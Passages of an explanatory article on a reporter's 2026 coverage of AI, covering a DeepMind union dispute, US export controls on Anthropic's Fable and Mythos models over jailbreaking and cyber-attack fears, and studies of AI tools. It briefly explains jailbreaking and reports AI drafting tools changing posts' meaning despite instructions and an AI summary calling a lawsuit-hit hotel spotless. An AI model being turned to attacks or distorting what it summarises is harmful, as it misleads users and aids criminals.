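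The union and the company disagreed about whether there had been a vote. According to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the union's members at DeepMind had voted by 98% to seek recognition. But a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in early May that "there has been no vote to unionize". The union had balloted only its own members, whereas recognition would cover around 1,000 staff at the London office. The result is therefore good evidence of members' views but poor evidence of what other staff thought.

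The accounts also presented the company's answer differently. The union announced that recognition talks were beginning, "an historic first", while Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) led with the refusal. Booth's headline put DeepMind "in talks" with the unions, but his story also reported that the company had declined to recognise them voluntarily. It had instead agreed to discussions through Acas, the public conciliation service, which could lead to a formal ballot.

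Union recognition might not give the staff what they wanted. One employee told Wired that a union would let them demand a say in how Google's products are used, but Semafor pointed out that British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions. The request Google turned down covered bargaining over pay, hours and holiday. A union could still embarrass the company over military contracts, and Semafor suggested that the dispute might encourage Google to slow its investment in Britain.

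### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The company had released Fable, a limited version of Mythos, to the public that week. It had made Mythos itself available to very few users because of that model's potential for cyber-attacks. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reported that Anthropic took both models offline to comply, but said it disagreed with the government's handling of the matter. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

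Officials were worried about jailbreaking, or getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A criminal could jailbreak a model that was good at finding software flaws and use it to break into computer systems. In late June, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government, and that Anthropic and the government were working on a policy for similar future cases.

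The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to make sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean a model's fit with human intentions or values rather than one country's interests.

Booth wrote that the controls were lifted because a government review had found Anthropic's strengthened safeguards sufficient. He included a warning from the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that cyber risks were growing fast. He also reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, objected to the government controlling which customers a company could serve. OpenAI had delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

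The episode is some evidence against Clark's pessimism about slowing AI down, since a government took a leading model off the market within days of its release. But it restricted only the use of the models, not the development of more powerful ones. It also acted alone, and British users lost access although Britain had no part in the decision. In July Booth reported on parliamentary scrutiny in which the American restrictions were treated as a growing risk to British sovereignty.

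### Booth's own position

Booth is not known to have given his own view on the risks of advanced AI in an opinion piece, podcast or talk. The forecasts of disaster in these stories come from the people he interviewed or went to hear. He comes closest to a judgement when he describes the Silicon Valley commuters, but that judgement concerns the pressure on them, not whether AI will escape human control.

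There is no known published criticism or praise of his reporting on frontier AI. Futurism and TechCentral.ie repeated what Kaplan and Clark had told the Guardian or their audiences, and focused on the predictions.

Booth has also covered risks other than catastrophe. Like the welfare algorithm, several of the AI systems he wrote about in 2026 were already affecting people in ordinary ways. In July he reported on research from Oxford and Potsdam into AI tools that help people draft messages. The tools changed the meaning of posts on subjects such as abortion and climate change, even when the researchers told them to preserve it. Tools from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral tended to make posts more liberal, while Grok, the AI system on the social network X, leaned to the right. The researchers warned that many such small changes could together shift public opinion.

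The same month, he covered an investigation by the consumer group Which? into AI summaries of hotel reviews on Tripadvisor. One summary described a hotel as spotless although it faced a mass lawsuit over food poisoning. Tripadvisor replied that it was refining its AI tools and that the summaries were meant to complement the full reviews.
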